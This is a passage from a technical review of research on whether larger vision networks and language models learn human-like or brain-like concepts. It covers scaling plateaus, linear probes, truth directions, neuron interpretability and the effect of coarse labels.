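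In the real data, all eight sets of recordings showed this kind of levelling off. Adding images raised the scores more than adding weights did, and the gains from weights ran out sooner. Gokce and colleagues checked the curves against 12 larger networks that they had left out of the fit, and these networks followed the predicted curves. Some had been trained on up to 2.2 billion images, and many had other training objectives. CLIP and two generations of DINO reached similar scores despite large differences in size and training data.

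Muttenthaler and colleagues had found a similar plateau in odd-one-out judgements, where models trained on 400 million captioned images matched people's choices about as well as models trained on 6.6 billion. The two results support each other because they come from different kinds of evidence, human choices and brain activity.

### Architecture matters when data is scarce

The networks with small training sets also help explain why Muttenthaler and colleagues found no effect of architecture. When trained on few images, the architectures in Gokce and colleagues' experiment differed markedly. CORnet-S, whose design imitates the stages and feedback loops of the primate visual system, scored high after minimal training. Vision transformers, which build in fewer assumptions about images, scored far lower. With more training, the gaps narrowed and the transformers could overtake CORnet-S. Muttenthaler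 and colleagues tested networks already trained on large datasets, where little of this difference would have remained.

The disagreement about accuracy is harder to explain. Gokce and colleagues found that networks that were better at their classification task also predicted brain responses better, with a correlation of 0.67 among ImageNet networks with at least 40% accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people.

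The results probably differ partly because the networks' accuracy varied for different reasons. Gokce and colleagues varied how much data and capacity their networks had, so a more accurate network had usually learned more about objects. In the earlier comparison, much of the variation came from training objectives and architectures, and changing the objective can improve accuracy while making the similarities less human. The measures also differ, and a linear readout can use information that has little influence on raw similarities. But the difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation between accuracy and agreement with people was still only 0.22 after Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted their linear transformation.

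### Is the plateau in the network or in the measurement?

A flat curve could mean that extra images no longer make the network more brain-like, or that the readout doesn't capture the improvement. Gokce and colleagues tested how much the scores depended on the readout by fitting it to different numbers of brain responses. The scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of responses, which had a larger effect than anything else they varied.

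When extrapolated, these curves eventually reached 1 for four of the human datasets, all with comparatively noisy recordings. They levelled off at around 0.8 for the largest fMRI dataset and a little above 0.9 for one of the monkey datasets. Such extrapolations are uncertain, but they suggest that much of the shortfall in a score of, say, 0.45 may come from having too few recordings to fit the readout, so the score doesn't mean that the network lacks more than half of what is in the brain.

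The comparison between training sets is more secure, because every network's readout was fitted to the same brain data. Gokce and colleagues repeated the comparison with RSA and a version of CKA that corrects for bias, neither of which needs a readout. The trends went in the same direction but were weaker. This suggests that more training makes brain-relevant information easier to extract, while the overall layout of the representation changes less.

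*Neural fine-tuning*, which trains networks directly on brain recordings, gives another reason to doubt that the plateau is a fixed limit. The researchers fitted the readouts, froze them, and then adjusted the network's own weights to predict brain responses more accurately. They alternated this with ordinary ImageNet training to preserve the network's ability to classify.

For a small vision transformer, the average score across the eight datasets rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The best result was for a larger transformer, which went from 0.539 to 0.547. Convolutional networks gained little or nothing. These are small effects, but there are good reasons to think they are real:

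- With one exception, a dataset with noisy EEG recordings, the gains grew with the number of recordings and showed no sign of levelling off.
- Training on one dataset usually improved the scores on others, including those from different recording methods.
- When the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer belonged to the right images, the scores fell.

So information about people (or monkeys) can make networks more similar to humans when more photographs of the usual kind no longer do. But the improvement is modest compared with what changing the measurement can produce. Replacing the linear readout with a more flexible one that is partly shared between people raised the average on six of the datasets from 0.516 to 0.527, without changing the network.

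The scaling curves also don't separate the number of images from their diversity, because a larger sample of ImageNet contains more breeds, backgrounds and viewpoints. In Uselis and colleagues' experiments with coloured shapes, extra pictures of the same combinations helped little, so the gains here may come largely from the added variety. If so, a plateau for collections like ImageNet may not apply to images that vary in other ways.

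### What different networks have in common

If training on enough varied images pushes networks towards human concepts, networks trained in different ways should share those concepts. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for shared concepts in 162 image networks and asked what determines how many of these concepts a network has.

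As in RSA, the researchers started from similarities between images. For each network, they computed a table S of the similarities between 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 for each kind of object. They then looked for a table W, with 50 non-negative numbers per photograph, such that

S ≈ WWᵀ.

Each of the 50 columns is a dimension, and two photographs count as similar if both have high values on the same dimensions. For example, a dimension might be high for all pictures of food. This gave 8,100 dimensions in total.

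Mahner and colleagues tested whether a dimension also exists in another network by pairing the two networks' dimensions one to one and calculating each pair's squared cosine similarity, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. A dimension's *universality* is its average score over the other 161 networks, which ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even two analyses of the same network typically reach 0.84, short of perfect agreement.

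The researchers then showed online participants the 64 photographs with the highest values on a dimension and asked what the photographs had in common. Participants rated 78% of the least universal dimensions as uninterpretable, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions were about the meaning of the pictures, either alone or together with their appearance. They also mostly varied between kinds of object, whereas the least universal ones varied more between photographs of the same kind of object.

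Universal dimensions were also closer to people's judgements. Networks with higher average universality agreed more often with people's odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.76) and better predicted activity in a high-level visual area of two macaques (0.74). With only the more universal half of their dimensions, the networks agreed with people 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

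But these human-like dimensions did not dominate the networks' representations. On average, removing a universal dimension damaged the reconstruction of the similarity table no more than removing one specific to that network. A typical network therefore also has many dimensions that people would not recognise, and these are as prominent as the human-like ones.

### Why scale did not predict shared concepts

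Mahner and colleagues found no reliable link between a network's average universality and its number of weights (a correlation of 0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). Six networks trained on standard ImageNet were no less universal than six similar ones trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version with about 21,000 classes instead of 1,000. Universality did not differ significantly between architectures either.

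The range of training set sizes accounts for much of this result's apparent conflict with the finding that more images make networks more brain-like. Gokce and colleagues trained networks on as few as 565 images and as many as 1.4 million, and most of the improvement came well before the maximum. The standard ImageNet set is already near that maximum, so a comparison between it and ImageNet-21K covers a range where adding images brings fairly little improvement. Mahner and colleagues' own results show that training as a whole matters a great deal, since average universality was 0.196 in trained networks and 0.047 in untrained ones.

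Universality, which measures what a network has in common with most others, is also a different outcome from similarity to people. The correlation of 0.76 means that differences in universality account for a little under 60% of the variation in agreement with people, so data could affect one more than the other. For example, if training on captions gives a network a clear dimension for sports equipment that most other networks lack, that dimension will count as specific to the network, even though it makes the network more like people.

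The comparisons between training sets are weak as well. The ImageNet comparison includes only 12 networks, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. ImageNet-21K also has finer labels than the standard set, so any effect of the extra images can't be separated from an effect of the labels. Seven CLIP networks trained on different web collections allow a cleaner test, because they share an architecture and objective. Their universality varied less than that of seven networks picked at random, which suggests that the choice between one huge, varied collection and another makes little difference.

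Narrow collections may be another matter. In a further comparison, Mahner and colleagues examined four networks with the same architecture and objective but different training images:

| Training images | Average universality |
|---|---|
| Faces only | 0.056 |
| Scenes | 0.086 |
| Varied objects (OpenImages) | 0.102 |
| Varied objects (ImageNet) | 0.106 |

The face dataset is more than twice as large as ImageNet, so a lack of images can't explain why the network trained on it came last. This fits the idea that data diversity matters more than quantity. However, the test used photographs of everyday objects, which puts a network trained only on faces at the same disadvantage as one trained on satellite images. Four networks are also too few to separate the effect of diversity from that of subject matter.

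The training task made a clearer difference. Mahner and colleagues compared 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different task. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on tasks involving three-dimensional structure. Networks trained on two-dimensional tasks came last, and one trained to remove noise from pictures scored lowest. All 25 scored below the typical network in the full set, but the task explained more of the variation in universality among them than any other factor in the study explained in its own comparison. So networks trained on the same images can learn quite different concepts when their tasks differ.

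## What scale does to concepts in language models

Once image networks had large training sets, making them larger did little to make them more similar to people. Language models have grown much more, and their concepts can have three properties. A concept is *separable* if a flat boundary in the model's representation space divides examples of it from everything else. It is *readable* if a person can look at a single unit and tell what it responds to. It is *human-like* if the model groups and ranks things as people do. A model can have one of these properties without the others. Growth seems to have improved separability for many concepts, but the evidence on readability and human-likeness is more mixed.

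### Linear probes and how they mislead

Researchers usually test separability with a *linear probe*, which is a linear readout fitted to predict a category. To test for positive emotion, for example, they run sentences labelled positive or negative through the model and record its activity, h, at one layer. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

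is high for the positive sentences and low for the negative ones, and test the probe on sentences they left out. The language model itself doesn't change. A common score is *AUC*, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A probe can score highly because it is flexible. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) derives a limit on how well linear readouts with weights of bounded size can fit random labels. For normally distributed activity, the limit grows in proportion to √(D/N), where D is the number of units in the layer and N is the number of labelled examples. A layer four times as wide therefore needs four times as many examples to keep the limit the same. Testing on held-out sentences exposes a probe that has only fitted noise, but a probe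 that has memorised individual words can still go undetected if the same words appear in the training and test sets.

A *control task* tests for this. Researchers assign each word a fixed random label, so that "river" might always be 1 and "walked" always 0, then train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the language model wouldn't have learned to represent them, and the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe got 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, the 95% would be weak evidence that the model represents the concept.

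*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used this measure to follow two language models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, through training. Probes for inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, were about as accurate early in training as late, but their selectivity rose. Probes for the *lemma*, the dictionary form that "walked" and "walking" share, became less accurate, so more training doesn't make every property of a text more separable. The fall in lemma accuracy and the rise in selectivity may be connected, because if word identity is harder to read off, words are also harder to memorise, which should lower control accuracy.

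Control tasks can't detect when a probe relies on a feature that is only correlated with the concept. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true and false statements in ordinary text also differ in style, topic and how often they occur. A probe for truth might therefore learn to recognise encyclopaedic prose, much as the bird classifier learned to recognise water. Henry (2026) found a possible case of this in *The Concept Allocation Zone*. Concepts with distinctive vocabulary, above all credibility, were sometimes already separable in the first layer or two, before the model had done much processing. Henry suspected that particular words made them separable, but a direct comparison with the model's word vectors didn't confirm this.

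Even a reliable probe shows only that the information is available. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers shift the model's activity along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes. Ravfogel and colleagues review earlier work in which the output did change when the probe was for truth. However, a model's answers sometimes disagree with what a probe finds inside it.

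### Larger models

With those cautions, larger models seem to separate abstract concepts better. Teo and colleagues used prompts describing pleasant events, such as an invitation from a crush, and unpleasant ones, such as someone not turning up. They plotted the activity of four models, from Qwen 0.5B to Llama 2 7B, along the two directions in which it varied most. In the third layer, the two kinds of prompt were mixed in every model. In the last layer, they formed separate clusters in the models with more than 3,000 units per layer and overlapped in the narrower ones.

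Teo and colleagues also trained probes on a broader range of models and tested them on emotions left out of the probes' training data. Accuracy was clearly higher in models with more than about 2,000 units per layer. Testing on new emotions makes it less likely that the probes relied on particular words. Teo and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to width, but the wider models also had more weights and came from different families, so the comparison can't establish that width is the cause.

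The choice of layer can also distort such comparisons. Henry measured separation at each layer as

S = ‖m_A − m_B‖ / √(½(v_A + v_B)),

where m_A and m_B are the average activity for text with and without the concept, and v_A and v_B are the total variances of the two groups. Across 35 models and seven concepts, including certainty and negation, S often had several peaks, with an average of 2.2 distinct regions per concept in each model. It could fall again in the final layers, as the model turned to predicting a particular next word. A plot of the last layer might therefore miss a concept that a small model separates well halfway up. S is itself only a rough guide, because it takes no account of whether the variation lies along the direction that divides the groups.

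### Truth during training

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear readouts from language models could recover the locations of places and the dates of events. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups also found directions in language models that separate true statements from false ones. A single truth direction often worked across subjects as different as arithmetic and geography. It was unclear why a model trained only to predict the next word would develop one.

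Ravfogel and colleagues propose that tracking whether statements are true helps a model predict text because false statements cluster. In a set of news articles with annotated events, 2.1% of the events that annotators were certain about were false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but they were both false 0.09% of the time. A model that detects one false claim can therefore assign a higher probability to another.

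They tested this with a small transformer trained on sequences of four tokens, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". In a fraction ρ of the sequences both answers were correct, and in the rest both were random. The network first memorised the correct answers and only later learned to separate true sequences from false ones.

In a simplified version, Ravfogel and colleagues could trace the mechanism:

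1. When the network reads "France's capital", it adds a prediction of "Paris" to its activity.
2. When it reads the actual answer, it subtracts that answer. If the answer is "Paris", the two largely cancel and the resulting vector is short. If the answer is "Rome", both remain and the vector is longer.
3. A standard operation called *layer normalisation* rescales every vector to the same length. This enlarges whatever else is in the short vector, such as the component that marks the position in the sequence, and a linear readout can detect the difference.
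4. The same rescaling makes the network more confident about the second answer when the first one was true.

To see whether a real model follows the same course, they examined snapshots of Pythia-6.9B. Each input contained four factual statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. They tested whether a probe could use the model's activity on the fourth to classify the first three as true or false.

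| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

True and false statements became much easier to separate with training, though the gains shrank towards the end. The untrained model scored well below chance, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little. Memorising and separating also overlapped more than in the small network, perhaps because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that layer normalisation produced the separation in Pythia, so the large model probably separates true from false statements in some other way.

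In the small network, the "true" answer is the one that usually follows a given subject in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the directions in real models similarly, as reflecting consistency with most of the training text. A widely repeated misconception could therefore end up on the "true" side, so the concept could be separable without quite matching the human one.

Grammatical concepts also tend to become more separable during training, but at different rates. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked how well a direction separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for five rules. Separation improved clearly for agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books"). Irregular past participles were separable early on, while one of two tests of subject–verb agreement stayed close to chance.

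### How often a concept has to appear

In Ravfogel and colleagues' small network, the amount the network gains from representing truth depends on how often it meets falsehood. If there are many possible answers, knowing whether a sequence is true reduces the loss on the second answer by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. That is 1 bit if half the sequences are false, 0.47 bits if a tenth are, and 0.08 bits if one in a hundred is. Even at one in a hundred, the network learned to separate true from false. With no false sequences at all, it learned to ignore the first statement when predicting the second answer, and no truth direction formed. The network needed some examples of the contrast, but surprisingly few relative to the rest of the data.

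Rarity probably matters in full-sized models too. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) looked for directions in Qwen3-4B that correspond to switching from one word to its counterpart, such as a male word to a female one or a word to its translation. The male–female direction was clear, and most language pairs had a fairly clear one. The directions were poor for languages with little training data and for closely related languages. The result for related languages shows that frequency isn't the only factor. It fits Saxe and colleagues' theory, in which a distinction is weak if its examples are rare or if its two sides have too much in common.

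These results don't give a minimum number of examples that holds for all concepts. Jermyn's figure of about ten occurrences came from toy networks, and a full-sized model may need far more. Counting mentions of a concept's name is also unlikely to help, since *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* found that those counts didn't predict when language models learned the concepts studied.

### Human-like similarity from text alone

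A concept can be separable in a model's representations and still be in the wrong position relative to other concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the whole arrangement of everyday objects in LLaMA3-70B, a language model trained only to predict text, with people's.

Single words can be ambiguous ("bat", for instance), so the study used descriptions instead. The model was given a series of descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then a new description whose word it had to supply. Its activity at that point served as its representation of the concept. It produced the exact word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% with 24. The similarities between its concepts also became more stable as the number of examples increased, and beyond 24 they hardly depended on which examples it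 was given.

Xu and colleagues then compared these representations with human data, using FastText, an older method that assigns each word a fixed vector, as a baseline:

| Comparison with people | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings for pairs of words (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| THINGS odd-one-out judgements | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Sorting objects into human categories | 90.6% | 77.9% |

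The odd-one-out score is well above the 33% expected from guessing, even though people had seen photographs and the model was given only descriptions, but it is well below the ceiling of about 68%. The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. People blind from birth also differ markedly from sighted people in their knowledge of colour, so this information may be hard to learn from text, or missing from it. If so, more text of the same kind might do little to close the gap.

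The representations also captured differences of degree within a category, such as how fast different animals are. Across 52 pairs of a category and a feature, the median correlation between the model's ordering and people's ratings was 0.82.

The evidence that scale produced this match is indirect. Xu and colleagues tested 66 other models on the description task, and larger ones generally did better. The models that did well arranged the concepts in similar ways, while the weak ones differed from each other. But the researchers compared these models with LLaMA3-70B, and compared only LLaMA3-70B with people. The results show that one large model is fairly human-like and that better models resemble it, but not how much closer to people a model gets with each increase in size.

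### Categories without typicality

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) directly compared language models with people and found little benefit from scale. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments and obtained a vector for each item from each of more than 40 models, which ranged from 300 million to 72 billion weights. For each model, they used the *k-means* algorithm to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the clusters by *adjusted mutual information*, which is 0 for chance-level agreement with the human categories and 1 for perfect agreement.

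Every model scored above chance, at around 0.55 at the best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word vectors from the early 2010s came close to recent models. BERT learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas most of the large models learned to predict the next word from the text before it. So the training objective may matter more than size here, as it did for image networks, although the sample included no very large models of BERT's type.

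Longer training also brought diminishing returns. In OLMo-7B, agreement with human categories rose from near zero to 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved gradually. During this later period, the layer that best matched human categories changed from the 29th to the 23rd.

Human categories have an internal structure as well as boundaries. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues ranked the members of each category by how close a model's vector for the member, such as "robin", was to its vector for the category name, such as "bird", and compared this order with people's typicality ratings. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most of the models that predict the next word. The layers that best separated categories matched the typicality ratings less closely than the input layer did.

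This is hard to reconcile with the strong correlations that Xu and colleagues found for features such as speed. The method may explain part of the difference. A word's input vector has no context, and its similarity to a category name is a crude measure of typicality, whereas Xu and colleagues gave the model a full description and several examples. Typicality may also be harder than a single feature, since it depends on many features. But Shani and colleagues got weak results from words in context too, so better prompts alone may not remove the difference.

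They also argue that language models compress categories more efficiently than people do, and lose meaning as a result. They score a set of clusters by adding the number of bits needed to specify an item's cluster (log₂K for K clusters of equal size) to the average squared distance between an item and its cluster's centre. The models' clusters scored lower than human categories, which is better on this measure. This is weak evidence of a different strategy, because the models' clusters were made with k-means, which minimises those squared distances, and human categories weren't chosen to do that.

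### Reading single neurons

Views on readability, the original subject of Olah's curve, have changed most in recent debate. Nanda objected that transformers (the standard design for language models) are easier to interpret when they have one layer than when they are large, the reverse of what Olah had seen in image networks. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* includes several replies. The large models of the time may not yet have left the valley, or tiny models may be easy to interpret only because they do so little, in which case the amount of ability that people can understand could still grow with size. Olah replied that superposition is the main obstacle in language models, because their features tend to be active more rarely than those of image networks and so are easier to store in superposition.

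Researchers usually look for superposition in a transformer's *MLP layers*, which process each token separately, between the layers that move information from token to token. The hidden units in MLP layers are called neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In an image network, for example, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers turned instead to *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks trained to re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

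In Anthropic's one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Even in a transformer with one layer, then, neurons can be hard to label, at least with the methods of 2023.

Recent work has returned to neurons as a unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that superposition had been the wrong diagnosis. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

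On this view, many neurons look muddled because they come to detect new things by association during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron detected unrelated things.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity to include. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have changed since then, so the increase isn't evidence that bigger models are more readable.

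Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't show that each neuron has only one function. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, though the situations that activate it have little else in common.

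### Does size make neurons easier to read?

In vision, size alone seems to make little difference. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) found that larger models were no easier to interpret. Cammarata's experiments also suggest this. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable in the original InceptionV1, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, with the same training data and no increase in size.

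Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser concepts. For example, a small network had a single neuron for cars where a larger one had neurons for many kinds of car. This counts against the original idea behind Olah's curve, that weak models use confused substitutes for concepts they can't express. It fits better with the theory that networks learn broad distinctions first and add finer ones if they have the capacity. But Cammarata's readings were informal and covered only one network design.

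In language models, each neuron may be about as readable in a large model as in a small one, while the number of neurons that matter grows. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activity raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models, 17 of them without experts, and measured how many neurons each model needs per token to stay within it. Four families without experts gave these results:

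| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in every family, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the total number of neurons grew much faster, so explaining a single prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model could involve about twenty times as many neurons as in the smallest. Neither figure measures whether people can interpret the neurons that remain, which Tigges and colleagues tested separately in the one model they studied. Using written descriptions of that model's neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. The descriptions worked best for strong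 activity.

A neuron that people can interpret doesn't necessarily separate examples the way people want. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and typical activity, then used them to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on human labels.

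## How the fineness of labels changes what is learned

Someone can correctly label a photograph of a beagle "beagle", "dog" or "animal", but the choice changes what a network has to learn. To learn breeds, it has to represent the difference between a beagle and a poodle, which it can ignore if both are labelled "animal". Finer labels also carry more information. Picking one of 1,000 equally common classes takes about 10 bits, and picking one of eight takes 3. Finer labels help a network recognise things, but in recent experiments broad labels made its overall arrangement of objects much more like people's, despite carrying less information.

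### Making broad classes

The main evidence comes from Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*. They needed labels at many levels of fineness for the same photographs, and made most of them from the representations of an existing network, such as CLIP:

1. Run all 1.26 million photographs in their copy of ImageNet through CLIP and scale each vector to length 1.
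2. Find the *principal components* of these vectors, which are the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, in order.
3. Split the photographs at the median of the first component, giving half of them a 1 and the other half a 0.
4. Do the same for the next components, always using the median of the whole collection.
5. Treat each pattern of 1s and 0s as a class.

Three components give 2³ = 8 classes, and six give 64. For example, a photograph above the median on the first and third components but not the second has the pattern 101. In CLIP, the first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second has big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other. The classes are broad, and with eight of them, even the smallest contains about 94,000 photographs.

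Mehta and Bonner then trained networks from random weights to predict these labels and compared them with networks trained on the original 1,000 classes. The main network resembled AlexNet, and only the labels and the size of the output layer changed. All the networks learned from the same million or so photographs, with three training runs for each set of labels. This isolates the effect of granularity much better than comparing ImageNet with ImageNet-21K.

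### Eight classes against a thousand

Mehta and Bonner used RSA to compare the networks with fMRI recordings from eight people and electrode recordings from two macaques. They chose each network's best layer on one set of pictures and scored it on another. In high-level visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes fit the recordings as well as or better than those trained on 1,000. In early visual areas, training made little difference. An untrained network best fit the macaques' V1, probably because the convolutional design already produces similar features.

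The advantage of training on fewer classes was larger for human similarity judgements. On a set of 380 THINGS objects, the network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes had an RSA score of 0.576, compared with 0.392 for 1,000 classes. The eight-class network did better on 82% of all 1,854 objects, and on average it did better in every group of objects, including living things and clothing.

Networks trained on broad classes also scored higher than all ten pretrained networks in the comparison, including DINOv3 and CLIP. A small network trained on 3 bits per picture from CLIP apparently arranged objects in a more human way than CLIP did. However, Mehta and Bonner didn't test these differences for statistical significance, and the pretrained networks differed in data and training methods as well as labels.

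The gain over 1,000 classes also appeared in two larger convolutional networks and a vision transformer, though with only one training run per setting. The transformer is the weakest evidence of the three, because Mehta and Bonner measured it after 20 of a planned 90 passes through the data.

The choice of broad classes mattered a great deal:

- Labels derived from AlexNet, from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet or from DINOv3 gave similar results to CLIP's. The exceptions were the sets of two and four classes from DINOv3, which brought no significant gain in human similarity.
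- Labels derived from raw pixels, which mostly reflect brightness and the layout of colours, made networks match high-level visual areas worse than an untrained network did.
- Eight handcrafted classes also beat 1,000 classes on human similarity. They combined three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor.
- Labels from WordNet needed at least ten classes to beat 1,000 on human similarity, and 57 to do so on the human brain data. Mehta and Bonner trained one network per WordNet level.

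The handcrafted and WordNet results show that the effect doesn't depend on labels from a trained network. However, each photograph got these labels through its original ImageNet class, so people had already sorted the photographs into fine categories. Only the pixel labels relied on neither a trained network nor fine human labels, and they failed. A few broad classes are enough to train a human-like arrangement, but finding the right classes requires outside knowledge.

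### Why fewer classes can look more human

Ordinary classification training penalises a network as much for calling a beagle a poodle as for calling it a teapot, so the labels give it no information about which classes are similar.

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) describes *neural collapse*, which happens when training continues long after a network gets every training example right. The network's last-layer vectors for each class shrink towards a single point, and the points for the K classes become equally far apart. Measured from their overall average, any two points have a cosine similarity of −1/(K − 1), which is −0.001 for 1,000 classes. In a fully collapsed network with separate labels for beagles, poodles and teapots, a beagle's vector would be exactly as far from a poodle's as from a teapot's. Real networks keep some of the visual likeness between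 beagles and poodles, but training on separate labels still pushes their vectors apart. With only eight classes, beagles and poodles will usually share a label, so training pulls their vectors together.

If this is right, labels that specify what classes have in common should help even if they aren't broad. In *Categories vs Semantic Features*, Suresh et al. tested this with two AlexNet models and 330,000 images from 86 categories. One model learned to name the category, and the other learned to produce all of its semantic features, the kind of properties that people list for an object. The second model's representations agreed better with human similarity judgements. Both models learned from the same categories, so the number of classes can't explain the difference.

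The advantage of broad labels on the brain data also depends on how researchers measure it. When Mehta and Bonner fitted linear readouts to predict individual voxels, networks trained on eight classes came close to the 1,000-class level in high-level areas and those trained on 32 matched it, but neither exceeded it. This fits an earlier finding by Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, that reweighting the features of ImageNet networks raised their match with high-level visual cortex by 124%. That result suggests that these networks have many of the right features in the wrong proportions. Broad labels may mainly correct the proportions, which a fitted readout can also do.

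Removing finer detail from a 1,000-class network didn't produce the same arrangement as training on broad classes. Mehta and Bonner reduced both kinds of network to their leading principal components to test the simpler possibility that 1,000-class networks already have the human arrangement in their strongest directions, obscured by finer detail. The network trained on broad classes matched the human arrangement better from three components onwards. They didn't make this comparison with CLIP, so CLIP's own leading components might still do as well as the networks that learned from them.

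How easy the tasks were doesn't explain the results either. Labels from some sources were easier to learn than labels from others, but the networks trained on them matched people and brains about equally well. Training on such simple tasks worked, which is hard to reconcile with the view that networks resemble brains because they are trained on demanding tasks.

### What the similarity score rewards

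Some of the advantage may come from how similarity was measured. Mehta and Bonner's main similarity test used 1,484 objects, which make 1.1 million pairs, and most pairs are of quite different things, such as a dog and a spanner. A network can therefore get a high rank correlation by sorting objects into broad groups, even if it represents no differences within each group.

Consider an idealised case. Suppose a fraction p of all pairs belong to the same group, and people find every such pair more similar than any pair from different groups. Suppose also that the network represents all members of a group identically and all groups as equally far apart. Its rank correlation with people is then

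√(3p(1 − p)).

With many objects in G equal groups, p is about 1/G:

| Groups | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |

The 0.57 for eight groups is almost the same as the real eight-class network's score, but this is a coincidence, since real judgements are less tidy and real networks represent more than group membership. The example still shows that a network could reach such a score without any human-like distinctions inside the groups, and that finer groups can lower the score even when people would recognise every group.

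The gain on 82% of objects doesn't rule this out, because an object's score also depends mostly on comparisons with other kinds of things. The THINGS judgements are more reliable for broad distinctions than for fine ones. So the evidence that broad labels improve the broad arrangement is strong, but testing whether they also help with finer similarities would require judgements within categories, such as which of three chairs is the odd one out.

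### Ten thousand photographs or a million

Mehta and Bonner also trained networks on only ten photographs from each ImageNet class, 10,000 in total, or about 1% of the training set. With broad labels, these networks matched human similarity judgements more closely than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million photographs. Even with 64 classes, the labels of 10,000 photographs would contain at most 60,000 bits, compared with about 10 million bits in the 1,000-class labels of the full set.

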